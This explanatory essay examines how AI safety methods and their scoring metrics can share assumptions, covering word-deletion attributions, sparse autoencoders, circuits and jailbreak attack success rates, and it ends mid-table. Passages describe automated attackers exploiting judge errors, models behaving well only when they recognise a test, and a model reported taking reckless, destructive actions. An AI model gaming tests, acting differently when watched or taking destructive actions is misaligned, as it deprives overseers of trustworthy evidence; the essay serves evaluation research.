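# Shared assumptions between AI safety methods and the metrics that score them

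## Safety methods, their targets and their success metrics

AI safety researchers build techniques for explaining, testing and controlling AI models, and they score those techniques with numerical metrics. Sometimes a technique and its metric depend on the same assumption, which makes a high score weaker evidence that the technique works than it appears to be.

Suppose a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, labels film reviews. For the review "The plot was dull but the cast was charming", it outputs a probability of 0.80 that the writer disliked the film. To find out why, a researcher deletes one word at a time and records how far the probability falls. Deleting "dull" lowers it to 0.35, the largest fall for any word, so the researcher reports that "dull" mattered most. A standard check of this explanation is to delete the word it names and measure the fall in probability.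 Here the fall is 0.45, which is a high score.

The 0.45 fall is the same one as before, because the researcher has counted one experiment twice. The researcher picked "dull" because removing it lowered the probability most, so no other single word could have scored higher. "Dull" may have driven the prediction, or the classifier may behave erratically when a word is missing ("The plot was but the cast was charming"). The probability falls by 0.45 in either case, so the check doesn't show which explanation is right.

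### Method, target and metric

The *method* is the technique being tested, here deleting words one by one to rank them. The *target* is what researchers want the method to find or achieve, here the words the classifier relied on. The *metric* is the number they take as evidence that the method reached its target, here the fall in probability.

The metric differs from the target, even when the two vary together. The metric measures how far the classifier's probability falls when the sentence is shortened, while the target is how much the classifier relied on a word in the full sentence. In the film example, both the method and the metric depend on the assumption that the fall tracks the reliance, which is roughly what it means for an assumption to be shared.

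Social scientists similarly distinguish qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety, from the instruments that measure them, such as questionnaires. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to safety testing, treating harmfulness as the unobservable quality and the success of an attack on a model as one way of measuring it.

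### Why researchers rarely see the target

A weather forecaster can wait until tomorrow and look out of the window. Safety researchers often have no equivalent.

The difficulty with explanations is that the numbers inside a neural network have no labels. Anyone with full access can print all of them, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count as an advantage over the study of brains in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals. But no line of that printout records that the model used the word "dull". *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes true explanations as "not practically observable". The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) concludes that researchers therefore fall back on proxies, and that different proxies rest on different assumptions.

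Asking people whether an explanation matches a model's reasoning does not help much, because they can judge only whether it sounds convincing, and a wrong explanation can sound convincing too. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) points out that anyone able to judge the match would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. For much the same reason, nobody can write a set of correct explanations to score against.

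People can often recognize a harmful response, but their judgment is slow and limited by what they know. For one experiment, Wan and colleagues collected 2,080 responses from two attacks on two language models, and the first author labeled half of them by hand using a written guideline. They note that an annotator who programs can tell whether code would work but may accept a made-up claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. Views of what is harmful also vary between languages and cultures. Software that improves its attacks by trial and error needs every attempt judged, far faster than a person can do it. For these reasons, researchers usually use other software to judge whether responses are harmful.

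### Ablation, attribution and faithfulness

*Ablation* means removing or replacing part of an input, or part of a model's internal activity, to see how the output changes. Deleting "dull" was an ablation of the input. Inside the model, researchers ablate *activations*, the numbers that the network's parts compute for a particular input. (Activations change with every input. The network's weights, which training sets, stay the same.)

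A researcher can delete a word from a text but has to replace an activation with another value, because later parts of the network require a number as input. Suppose one part of a language model produces the value 6 on the text "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". Its average over a large collection of texts is 2, and its value on another text picked at random is −1.

- *Zero ablation* replaces the 6 with 0.
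- *Mean ablation* replaces it with the average, 2.
- *Resample ablation* replaces it with the value from the other text, −1.

The researcher then checks how the probability of "Paris" changed. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) takes the average over 20,000 samples, separately for each position in the text.

Replacing a part's output with zero removes everything the part contributes, including whatever it adds on every input. Replacing it with the mean keeps that constant contribution and removes only what was particular to the Eiffel Tower sentence. Replacing it with a resampled value also brings in information from the wrong sentence. The choice of replacement could therefore change how important a part appears.

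When the replacement comes from another input, researchers also call the method *patching*. They often choose an input that differs in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in the city of", where the right answer becomes "Rome". Barez and colleagues write the effect of patching a set of parts as *M*(normal run) − *M*(patched run), where *M* is some score of the output, such as the model's preference for the correct answer.

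An *attribution* is a set of scores for how much each input feature or model component contributed to an output. For the film review, the scores might be 0.45 for "dull", 0.05 for "plot" and −0.15 for "charming", whose score is negative because deleting it raises the probability of a bad review. Scores can also come from gradients instead of deletion. Saliency maps, an older technique for image classifiers, use gradients to estimate how much the output would shift if each pixel changed very slightly.

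*Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. For example, if a bank's model rejects an applicant because of her postal code, an explanation that cites her low income is unfaithful, even though a loan officer may find it plausible.

To measure faithfulness, researchers commonly go back to ablation. The check in the film example has a name, *comprehensiveness*. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write it as

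*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*),

where *x* is the input, *R* is the set of words that the explanation selects, and *s* is the probability the model gives to the class it originally predicted. Higher is better. Its companion, *sufficiency*, keeps only the selected words and deletes the rest:

*s*(*x*) − *s*(*R* alone).

A lower sufficiency score is better. If the classifier gave a probability of 0.78 when shown only the word "dull", sufficiency would be 0.02, and "dull" would seem to account for nearly all of the prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, describes both scores as measures of how the model responds when features are missing.

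### Circuits and sparse autoencoders

Attributions to words leave out what happens between input and output. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to explain this by studying the model's internal computations. Most current language models are transformers, which consist of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which transform the information at each position.

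A *circuit* is a subset of these components and their connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, carries out one task. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model has to continue the text A B C A B. One attention head copies information about each token (a word or piece of a word) to the next position, so the position holding C also carries information about B. At the second B, a later head attends to that position and predicts C. Together the two heads form a circuit for continuing a repeated pattern.

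*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the two usual criteria for judging whether a proposed circuit is the right one. Removing the circuit should damage performance on the task (necessity), and the circuit on its own should reproduce the behavior (sufficiency, now applied to components and not words). Both tests are ablations, and whoever runs them must decide, among other things, what should replace the activity they remove. Many methods for finding circuits also work by patching components or connections and keeping those that change the output.

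Whole heads and blocks are coarse units. Single neurons are finer, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore look for *features* as directions in activation space, meaning patterns of activity across many neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, smaller network used to find these features. It learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary.

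Suppose a layer of the model produces 2,000 numbers at each position. The autoencoder's dictionary might hold 16,000 entries, each a pattern of 2,000 numbers. At each position, the autoencoder selects perhaps 50 entries, multiplies each by a strength and adds them up. The sum should come close to the original 2,000 numbers. These proportions are realistic, since Barez and colleagues cite dictionaries four to eight times as wide as the layer as standard for middle layers, and between 32 and 150 active entries in one common design. At the word "bridge" in a travel article, one active entry might be a pattern that appears wherever a text mentions bridges, and another might be a pattern that goes with Californian place names. Researchers label each entry by reading the passages on which it is most active.

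Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding activations closely with few entries. One common metric, *explained variance*, is the share of the variation in the activations that the rebuilt version captures, where 1 is perfect. The target is the set of features that the model itself computes with, but an autoencoder can rebuild activations very closely even if no single entry corresponds to one of those features.

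### Red teaming, judges and attack success rate

*Red teaming* is the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. With language models, it usually means trying to draw out harmful responses. A prompt that gets past a model's training to refuse is a *jailbreak*. People can write jailbreaks by hand, and developers increasingly have other models write them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes attacker models that OpenAI instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Some of the attackers hold a conversation with the model under test and adjust their strategy after each answer.

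The *judge* is the classifier or language model that decides whether a response counts as harmful or successful. The simplest judges check the response against a list of refusal phrases, such as "I can't help with that", and count the attack as successful if none appear. *Attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attempts that the judge marks as successful. If an attacker makes 200 attempts and the judge marks 30 as successful, the ASR is 15 percent.

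Researchers sometimes score requests instead of individual attempts, giving the attacker several tries at each request and counting it as a success if any try works. If each try independently has a 5 percent chance of success, allowing 15 tries raises the success rate to about 54 percent (1 − 0.95<sup>15</sup>). OpenAI uses a strict rule of this kind in its tests with conversational attackers, where the model passes only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all *n* allowed attempts.

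Wan and colleagues use an example to illustrate how much an attack's measured success depends on the judge. Asked for fake news, a model writes an obviously silly headline about a Tesla that runs on pizza and notes that it is false. A judge that checks for a list of refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack because the model did not refuse. A safety classifier might flag the response if misinformation is among its categories, and a language model's verdict depends on the criteria in its instructions. A person might well conclude that the headline could not hurt anyone. The target is a truly harmful response in every case, but the metric changes with the judge. In some automated red teaming, the judge's score also guides the attacker's next prompt, which makes the judge part of both the method and the metric.

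### What depends on the scores

People act on explanations. Shanklin and colleagues mention a clinician who wants to know whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer who uses an explanation to find the cause of an error. In the United States, a lender that turns down a loan application must by law send the applicant the principal reasons, and where a model made the decision, an attribution method may supply them. If the method's faithfulness score is high only because the method and the metric share a mistake, the lender gives the applicant the wrong reasons.

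Developers use red-teaming scores to help decide whether to release models. When OpenAI opened a public page of results on jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations in 2025, it said it used such evaluations as "one part of our decision making about model safety and deployment", NBC Miami reported. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that findings from outside evaluators contribute to its launch decisions. But Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates often cannot support the conclusions people draw from them about which system is safer or which attack is stronger.

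Tests of behavior have a further weakness, which Barez and colleagues discuss at length: a model that can recognize a test may behave well only during the test. This is a good reason to examine the model's internals, and developers now include such analyses in their release documents. In an earlier system card, Anthropic cited interpretability analyses as evidence that when its model Mythos 5 took reckless or destructive actions for a user, it was aware that those actions were transgressive. The model's outputs alone could not settle that claim. The strength of the evidence depends on the methods behind the analyses, and on whether the scores used to justify those methods test anything the methods did not already assume.

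## What it means for a method and its metric to share an assumption

Every method shares some assumptions with the metric that scores it. A researcher who deletes words from a classifier's input to explain its output, and then deletes words again to check the explanation, assumes both times that the computer loaded the right classifier. Overlaps like this are mostly harmless, but they become a problem when the score would stay high even if the assumption were wrong.

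Call the assumption *A*. The problem arises when

- the method reaches its target only if *A* holds,
- the metric tracks the target only if *A* holds, and
- the score would be about as good if *A* were false.

In the film review example, *A* is the claim that the drop in probability after deleting a word measures how much the classifier relied on that word. The score is 0.45 even if *A* is false.

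A method and its metric can share an assumption without harm if the score drops when the assumption is false. Suppose researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell whether the model is processing a true or a false statement. The correct answers are in a separate file, and both training and scoring rely on the assumption that row 412 of the file belongs to statement 412. If someone had shuffled the file, the probe would have nothing to learn and its accuracy would fall to about 50 percent. An accuracy of 95 percent is therefore good evidence that the rows match the statements.

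To find out which assumptions a method and a metric share, someone has to write down the assumptions of each, which researchers often don't do. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, propose a form for anyone who introduces a metric for explanations. It has one field for the metric's assumptions and another for how a method could score highly without getting any better. They fill one in for deletion AUC, a metric that masks the top-rated features one at a time and tracks how the model's confidence changes. One assumption on the card is that the masking value (zeros, an average or a blur) does not itself break the model. A method that ranks features by masking them the same way makes the same assumption. The card covers only the metric, so a reader would have to list the method's assumptions separately and compare them with the card.

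A method and its metric can also share an assumption by accident. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), which discusses search systems that language models grade, warns that a system and its grader can end up with the same heuristics even when separate teams build the two.

### How sharing keeps the score high

Sometimes the agreement is *built in*, because the metric's result follows algebraically from the way the method works. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.80 for a full review and 0.50 for an empty text, and a method has to divide the difference of 0.30 among the words. It estimates a share for every word except the last, and gives the last word whatever remains. A metric that checks whether the shares add up to 0.30 will then always be satisfied.

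The shares always add up, because the method got the last one by subtraction. The method and the metric both assume that each word contributes a fixed amount, whatever the other words are. The phrase "not bad" violates this assumption, because "bad" counts against a film on its own but in its favor after "not". The shares still add up to 0.30, and they would also add up for a classifier with random weights. The check on "dull" works the same way, since the metric repeats a subtraction the method has already done.

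In other cases the metric is the method's *own objective*, the quantity that the method optimizes. For example, researchers train sparse autoencoders to rebuild activations and often score them by how accurately they do so. A bug in the training code or a dictionary that is too small will produce a low score, so a high score shows that the training worked. But the training can work whether or not *A* is true.

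*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) distinguishes results on metrics that share an assumption with the method from other kinds of evidence. The paper describes a language model with a built-in module of concepts. One metric is how much of each prediction comes from that module, which one of the training losses pushes the model to increase. Another is whether the pattern learned for each concept points to words with related meanings. No training objective directly rewarded this, so a good result was less assured.

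Finally, a method can *select the metric's errors*. Suppose a metric wrongly accepts 5 percent of bad outputs, and a method produces only bad outputs. If the method submits one output per task, it scores 5 percent. If it produces 20 per task and submits any that the metric accepts, it scores about 64 percent (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, assuming independent errors), although its outputs are no better. Red-team attacks that use a judge's score to choose the next prompt can benefit this way. Gipiškis and Kurasova describe a similar risk for deletion AUC, in which a method could choose features whose removal makes an image look so unnatural that the model's confidence collapses, whether or not the model was using them.

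Selecting for a metric's errors inflates the score but doesn't guarantee a high one, because there may be few errors to find. Only built-in agreement is strictly guaranteed. A single case can combine several of these. For example, an attacker trained hard against a judge is optimizing the judge's score, and will probably also select for the judge's mistakes.

### How much a pass is worth

Whether a score would be "about as good" if *A* were false is a matter of degree. A likelihood ratio puts a number on it. Researchers fix a passing score in advance and compare how often the method would pass in each case:

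likelihood ratio = *P*(pass if *A* is true) / *P*(pass if *A* is false).

By Bayes' rule, the odds that *A* is true after a pass equal the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio. Suppose a researcher initially gives *A* a probability of 0.5.

| Pass rate if *A* is true | Pass rate if *A* is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of *A* after a pass | Probability of *A* after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
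| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | (never fails) |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.11 |

When agreement between the method and the metric is built in, the method always passes, so the researcher learns nothing about *A*. If the method passes with probability 0.95 when *A* is true and 0.80 when *A* is false, a pass raises the probability of *A* only from 0.50 to 0.54. With pass rates of 0.90 and 0.20, a pass raises it to 0.82. That test is far more useful, even though a method that works is slightly more likely to fail it.

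When a test is easy to pass, a failure is more informative than a pass. Suppose the probability of *A* is 0.50 before the test, and the probability of passing is 0.95 if *A* is true and 0.80 if *A* is false. A pass raises the probability of *A* to only about 0.54, while a failure cuts it to 0.20.

Repeating a test may not help much. If a method always passes, whether or not it works, a hundred passes on a hundred models leave the probability that it works at 0.50. If it passes with probability 0.95 when it works and 0.80 when it doesn't, ten independent passes would raise that probability from 0.50 to about 0.85. But the passes are unlikely to be independent. If most classifiers behave erratically when words are missing, that could explain all ten.

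The pass rate when *A* is false is hard to estimate because researchers need cases in which they know *A* is false, such as a model they built to violate *A*.

### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, has long argued for a similar requirement. In *Severe Testing* (2025), she holds that data support a hypothesis only if they agree with it and the test would very probably have given a worse result if the hypothesis were false. She calls such a test severe. For a pass-or-fail test, severity is roughly 1 minus the pass rate when the hypothesis is false, which gives 0, 0.20 and 0.80 for the three rows of the table.

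But Mayo would not accept a likelihood ratio as a substitute. She objects that the ratio may compare a hypothesis with a poor rival. If the hypothesis that 90 percent of swans are white is compared with the hypothesis that all swans are black, a single white swan makes the ratio infinite, but it does almost nothing to show that the figure is 90 percent and not 30. She also objects that the ratio stays the same whether researchers named their hypothesis in advance or searched through many and kept the one that fitted best. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, whose work she criticizes, agree that the ratio ignores how severe the test was, and many Bayesians see nothing wrong with that.

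The ratio in the table avoids much of this. It compares *A* with the denial of *A*, so it leaves out no third possibility, and its pass rates describe the whole procedure, including any searching. But "*A* is false" still covers many situations. A classifier might mishandle missing words in every review or only in short ones, and a method with an average pass rate of 0.20 could still pass nearly always in one situation. Mayo's approach has the advantage of making researchers ask about each possible flaw separately.

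In *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, Mayo (2008) also explains why guaranteed agreement is not always bad. She discusses an example from the philosophers Hitchcock and Sober, in which Marsha measures her desk with a tape and concludes that it is 150 centimeters long, give or take one. Whatever the desk's length, Marsha will report a length that fits her reading. Hitchcock and Sober thought that a demand for severe tests would therefore wrongly condemn her measurement. Mayo replies that they have confused two probabilities. Marsha is certain to report some length that fits her reading, but she is very unlikely to report a false one. Had the desk been 200 centimeters long, she would have said 200.

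Now suppose Marsha checks her answer by measuring again with the same tape. The second reading will probably show whether her hand slipped the first time, but if the tape has stretched, both readings will be wrong by the same amount and will agree. Both readings depend on the tape being accurate, so comparing them can't show whether it is.

### Goodhart's law

Several better-known problems also make scores look too good, and each has its own fix. The most familiar is Goodhart's law, which began as a remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart and is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

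Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) express Goodhart's law mathematically in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. Let *G* be the goal, *M* the metric and *ξ* the discrepancy between them, so that *M* = *G* + *ξ*. They represent optimization by considering only outcomes in which *M* exceeds a threshold *m*, and then raising *m*. How *G* changes as *m* rises depends on how often large discrepancies occur.

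Suppose *G* and *ξ* are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances of 4 and 1. When *M* exceeds a high threshold *m*, *G* averages about 0.8*m*, so raising the metric still improves the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign, although the correlation between *M* and *G* approaches zero among the very best outcomes, which makes *M* useless for ranking them. In another of their cases, very large discrepancies are much more common than very large values of the goal, and they tend to occur when the goal is low. Selecting for a high *M* then mostly selects for a high *ξ*, and *G* falls toward its minimum, which is the strong form of the law.

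Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed something like this in 2023, in an experiment that *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes. They optimized a system against a reward model, which is a model trained to predict human judgments. As they optimized harder, the reward model's score kept rising, while performance on the true objective peaked and then declined. (The "true" objective was a second, fixed reward model that stood in for human labels, so the result is only as good as that substitute.)

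Gao and colleagues' reward model was a reasonable guide until they optimized too hard against it. They could see the decline because they had a second score that the system was not optimized to raise. Goodhart's law requires this kind of optimization, but a shared assumption is a fault even without it. The word shares, for example, add up to 0.30 on the first attempt, before anyone has optimized anything. The two faults overlap when optimization leads a method to the metric's errors.

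### Contaminated tests and inaccurate tests

Contamination means that a model saw the test questions or answers during training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents a case. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from public software projects, and a model solves a task if its code passes hidden tests. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so from little more than a task's ID number.

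Replacing a benchmark's problems fixes contamination, at least until the new ones leak too. OpenAI now recommends a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of contamination. But if a method and its metric share an assumption, replacing the problems doesn't help, because both would still rely on that assumption for every new problem.

A metric can also be inaccurate for reasons unrelated to any particular method's assumptions. OpenAI audited 138 of the SWE-bench problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent of them. The rate for all 500 problems is probably lower, since faulty problems are harder to solve. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so many correct solutions failed. An error like this lowers the score of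 anyone who solves the problem another way. A shared assumption instead makes the metric go wrong in the same cases as the method and in the method's favor.

Inaccuracy and contamination can also occur together. On another problem, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. A model that had seen the answer could pass that faulty test more easily.

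### Double dipping and held-out data

Neuroscientists use the term *double dipping* for choosing part of a data set because it shows an effect and then measuring the effect in the same data. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) reviewed 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one such analysis in 57 of them, or 42 percent, and another 20 papers gave too little information to tell.

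They also showed how large the effect can be. People in a brain scanner judged pictures of objects as either living or not living, or as pleasant or unpleasant. The researchers used all the data to select the points in one brain region whose activity differed between conditions. They then trained a classifier on half of the scanning runs and tested it on the other half. It identified both the kind of object and the judgment task with more than 90 percent accuracy. When they ran the same analysis on random numbers, the accuracy was about as high.

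The data had been split only after the points were selected. By chance, some points in the random data differed between conditions in the same way in both halves, and those were the points selected. When Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected the points using independent data, accuracy on the random data fell to chance (50 percent). On the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, but accuracy for the kind of object remained at about 75 percent.

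Testing on held-out data, which researchers have not used to build or select anything, prevents double dipping because chance patterns in one sample seldom recur in the next. But a false assumption will still be false on the new data. If a classifier behaves erratically when words are missing, it will do so on held-out reviews too, and deleting the top-ranked word will still give a high score.

Hagmann and Riezler (2021) show in *False perfection in machine prediction* how badly held-out data can mislead. They trained a neural network to find earlier patents relevant to a new one. An earlier patent counted as relevant if the applicant or a patent examiner had cited it, or if it belonged to the same patent family. The network's inputs included those same three facts, along with two measures of text similarity. Trained on 1,500 patents and tested on 500 others, the network got a perfect F1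 score (a standard measure that penalizes both missed items and false alarms).

The network had learned the rule that produced the labels, and that rule also held for the new patents. When Hagmann and Riezler set the citation inputs to zero in the test data, the F1 score dropped from 100 percent to 0. A network trained without those inputs reached 75.9 percent, which is a better estimate of how well text similarity can find relevant patents. The shared assumption is that citations and patent families identify relevance, and the score would have been perfect even if examiners had cited patents at random.

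They found the same problem in medicine. Doctors score liver failure by applying thresholds to one blood measurement, bilirubin. A network that received bilirubin among its 45 inputs predicted the score with 98.1 percent accuracy on 80,671 measurement points outside its training set, and further analysis showed that it had essentially relearned the thresholds.

Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, makes a related distinction between circular analyses of noise, such as double dipping, and circular analyses of knowledge. In the latter, a researcher presents as a discovery something that known facts already imply, and tests it only against a comparison that leaves those facts out. In one of his examples, a toy brain network has a core of regions that seem unusually easy to control. The core looks significant (*p* < 0.01) compared with random networks that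 match each region's number of connections, but not when the random networks also match the known clusters of regions (*p* = 0.36). The significant result would probably replicate in new data and be just as misleading. Rubinov found at least one such analysis in 56 percent of the studies he evaluated.

### The inverse crime

The fault most like a shared assumption is the *inverse crime*, a term from a textbook by Colton and Kress. It can occur when researchers study an *inverse problem*, in which they work backward from measurements to their causes. Electrical impedance tomography, for instance, uses voltages measured on the skin to reconstruct how well different parts of a body conduct electricity. Because researchers rarely know the true conductivity inside a real body, they test their algorithms on simulated data. They commit the inverse crime if they use the same mathematical model to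 simulate the data and to work backward from it.

This case fits the definition above because the algorithm works on real bodies only if the model describes them well, and success on simulated data predicts success on real bodies only under the same condition. The algorithm would do just as well on the simulated test if the model described no real body. Unlike in most AI safety cases, the researchers wrote the model themselves and can replace it. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms* advises them to simulate the data on a different mesh, the grid that divides the body into small cells for the calculation.

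The *AdjointFlow* paper (2026) tests whether its machine-learning method for inverse problems depends on the quirks of one numerical solver. For one task, the researchers trained the method on data from a highly accurate solver, then tested it on data from two less accurate ones, which changed the simulated measurements by up to 10 percent. All three solvers approximate the same physical equations, so the test can't show whether those equations describe the real object well.

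Wirgin, in *The inverse crime*, disputes that using the same model twice always leads to an easy success. In his example, a wave bounces off a flat mirror, and the task is to work out the mirror's position from the reflection. The reflection is the same whenever the mirror moves by half a wavelength. With a wavelength of 2 centimeters, a mirror at 3 centimeters gives the same reading as one at 4 or 5, so the algorithm can't determine which position is correct even when its model is exactly right. Wirgin says that committing the inverse crime is useful because it reveals this ambiguity, which measurements at other frequencies can resolve.

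He adds that using two different models has a drawback. If the data come from a quadratic formula and the algorithm assumes a linear one, the algorithm will get the wrong answer, and the error grows with the difference between the formulas. This is true, but the same error would appear if reality were quadratic, and a cautious researcher would want to know about it. His mirror example is more persuasive. An algorithm that fails when its model is perfect is unlikely to do better on real data, so failing the test is informative even though passing it gives little evidence about the model.

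### Circularity across a field

In these examples the target is fixed. The film classifier relied on certain words, whatever metric the researcher chose. Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, describes a larger process in which the target changes. Researchers build a benchmark around some theory of an ability such as reasoning. They treat a good score as proof of the ability and design systems to score well, and eventually the field takes "reasoning" to mean whatever the benchmark measures. Kalaitzidis calls this the *circularity problem* and distinguishes it from contamination, which is a leak of test data, and from Goodhart's law, which assumes a fixed goal that the metric stops tracking.

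He proposes an audit in four steps:

1. Specify the ability that the researchers claim for their system.
2. Identify the theoretical assumptions about what that ability requires.
3. Work out what the system and its environment must be like if those assumptions are right.
4. Test whether the benchmark can tell a system with the ability from one that gets the same results in a simpler way.

A benchmark fails if a system without the claimed mechanism could pass it, or if it can't identify a system that has the mechanism.

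Kalaitzidis applies the audit to a 2026 proposal by Dupoux, LeCun and Malik for machines that learn autonomously. The proposal draws partly on cybernetics, which treats learning as constantly correcting errors through feedback from the environment. One of the proposal's tests compares how many attempts a system and a human need to learn a new task. Kalaitzidis argues that a system with no live feedback could do well on this test by drawing on earlier training. He suggests interrupting the feedback to see whether the learning changes.

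He did not build such a system or run the test, so the false pass is a prediction. His standard is also stricter than a likelihood ratio. If 20 percent of systems without the mechanism pass and 90 percent of systems with it pass, the benchmark fails his audit but still provides useful evidence. However, the question in his last step applies easily to a single method and metric because it concerns the ratio's denominator, which is how often something passes when the claim about it is false.

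Researchers have since answered that question for one widely used kind of test. In automated interpretability, a language model writes an explanation of what activates some part of another model. A scorer, usually another language model, uses the explanation to judge which passages of text, or which words in them, activate that part. If the scorer does well, researchers conclude that the explanation is good. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes a simple rule that does not use the explanation, only clues in how the test data were put together. On one common version of the test, the rule outperformed the language-model scorers in every stored data set the researchers measured. A high score is therefore possible with no explanation at all, and the paper recommends publishing the score of the best such rule next to every result. The finding does not show that the scorers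 failed to use the explanations, or that the clues changed which explanations scored highest.

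## Input attributions computed and scored by removing features

Researchers call the method from the film review *leave-one-out attribution*, or occlusion. It gives feature *i* the score

*a*<sub>*i*</sub> = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without feature *i*),

where *f*(*x*) is the model's output for the full input, usually the probability of the class it predicted. A widely used metric, the *area over the perturbation curve* (AOPC), also removes features. It takes a ranking from any attribution method, removes the *k* highest-ranked features from each of *N* inputs and averages the fall in probability:

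AOPC(*k*) = (1/*N*) Σ [*p*(*x*<sub>*n*</sub>) − *p*(*x*<sub>*n*</sub> without its top *k* features)].

Researchers often give *k* as a percentage of the input, and some versions average over every *k* from zero to the whole input.

In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) consider the case where *k* is one deleted token. The expression in brackets is then the leave-one-out score of the token the method ranked first, so AOPC is the average leave-one-out score of the top-ranked tokens. Leave-one-out always ranks the token with the highest such score first, as with "dull" in the film review, so no other method can beat it. Ju and colleagues conclude that a metric like this measures how similar two attribution methods are rather than faithfulness.

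Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, prove a similar result for two other published metrics. One is how often deleting the top-ranked word changes the model's decision. The other is the rank correlation between a method's scores and the falls in probability when each word is deleted alone. Leave-one-out gets the best possible result on both. On a classifier of film-review sentences, its correlation was 1.000, as the proof guarantees. The runner-up, LIME, which fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input, reached 0.527.

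The identity no longer holds with two or more deletions, because deleting two words together can have a different effect from deleting each alone. The metric still depends on how the model responds to missing words, but leave-one-out is no longer guaranteed the best score.

### Infidelity and the explanation that minimizes it

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, worked out this dependence for a whole family of metrics. Let Φ be the list of attribution scores and *I* a random list of amounts to subtract from the features. Multiplying each score by the amount subtracted from its feature and adding up the results, written *I*<sup>T</sup>Φ, gives a predicted fall in the output. *Infidelity* is the average squared error of that prediction:

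INFD(Φ) = E[(*I*<sup>T</sup>Φ − (*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*)))<sup>2</sup>].

Lower is better. The researcher has to decide which perturbations *I* to use and how often. For any such choice, the paper's Proposition 2.1 gives the explanation with the lowest infidelity, provided that the matrix E[*II*<sup>T</sup>] can be inverted:

Φ* = (E[*II*<sup>T</sup>])<sup>−1</sup> E[*II*<sup>T</sup> IG(*I*)].

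IG stands for *integrated gradients*, a method that averages the model's gradients along a straight line, here from *x* − *I* to *x*. Its useful property is that *I*<sup>T</sup>IG(*I*) equals the actual fall, *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*). Substituting that in gives

Φ* = (E[*II*<sup>T</sup>])<sup>−1</sup> E[*I* (*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*))],

which is the formula for least-squares regression. The best explanation is therefore the linear model that best fits the perturbations the researcher picked. Yeh and colleagues show which familiar methods come out of it:

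| Perturbations the researcher chooses | Explanation with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| Set one feature at a time to zero | Leave-one-out |
| Change one feature at a time by a tiny amount | The gradient |
| Set random groups of features to zero, with particular weights for group size | Shapley values |
| Move all features to a fixed baseline at once | Any explanation whose scores add up to the total change |

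(Except for the gradient, the scores in the right-hand column are Φ* multiplied by the size of each feature or its change.)

The choice of perturbations therefore determines which method scores best. Yeh and colleagues regard this as a strength, because it puts existing methods into one framework and yields new ones, such as an attribution based on blanking out square patches of an image. It is a good way to design an explanation for a stated purpose, but a much weaker way to compare methods, because anyone who knows the perturbations can work out in advance which method will score best.

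The last row of the table is *completeness*, the requirement that the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and for the baseline. Integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy it by construction. Completeness can also serve as a metric, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that these methods then pass trivially. The word shares that had to add up to 0.30 are an example.

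### A worked example with three features

Suppose a model's output is 0.9 if feature *a* or feature *b* is present, plus 0.1 if *c* is present. All three are present, so the output is 1.0.

Removing either *a* or *b* alone changes nothing because the other is still there. Removing *c* causes a drop of 0.1. Leave-one-out therefore gives (0, 0, 0.1). Shapley values instead average what each feature adds over every order in which the features can be added. Whichever of *a* and *b* comes first adds 0.9 and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so the Shapley values are (0.45, 0.45, 0.1).

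| Metric | Leave-one-out | Shapley values | Better score |
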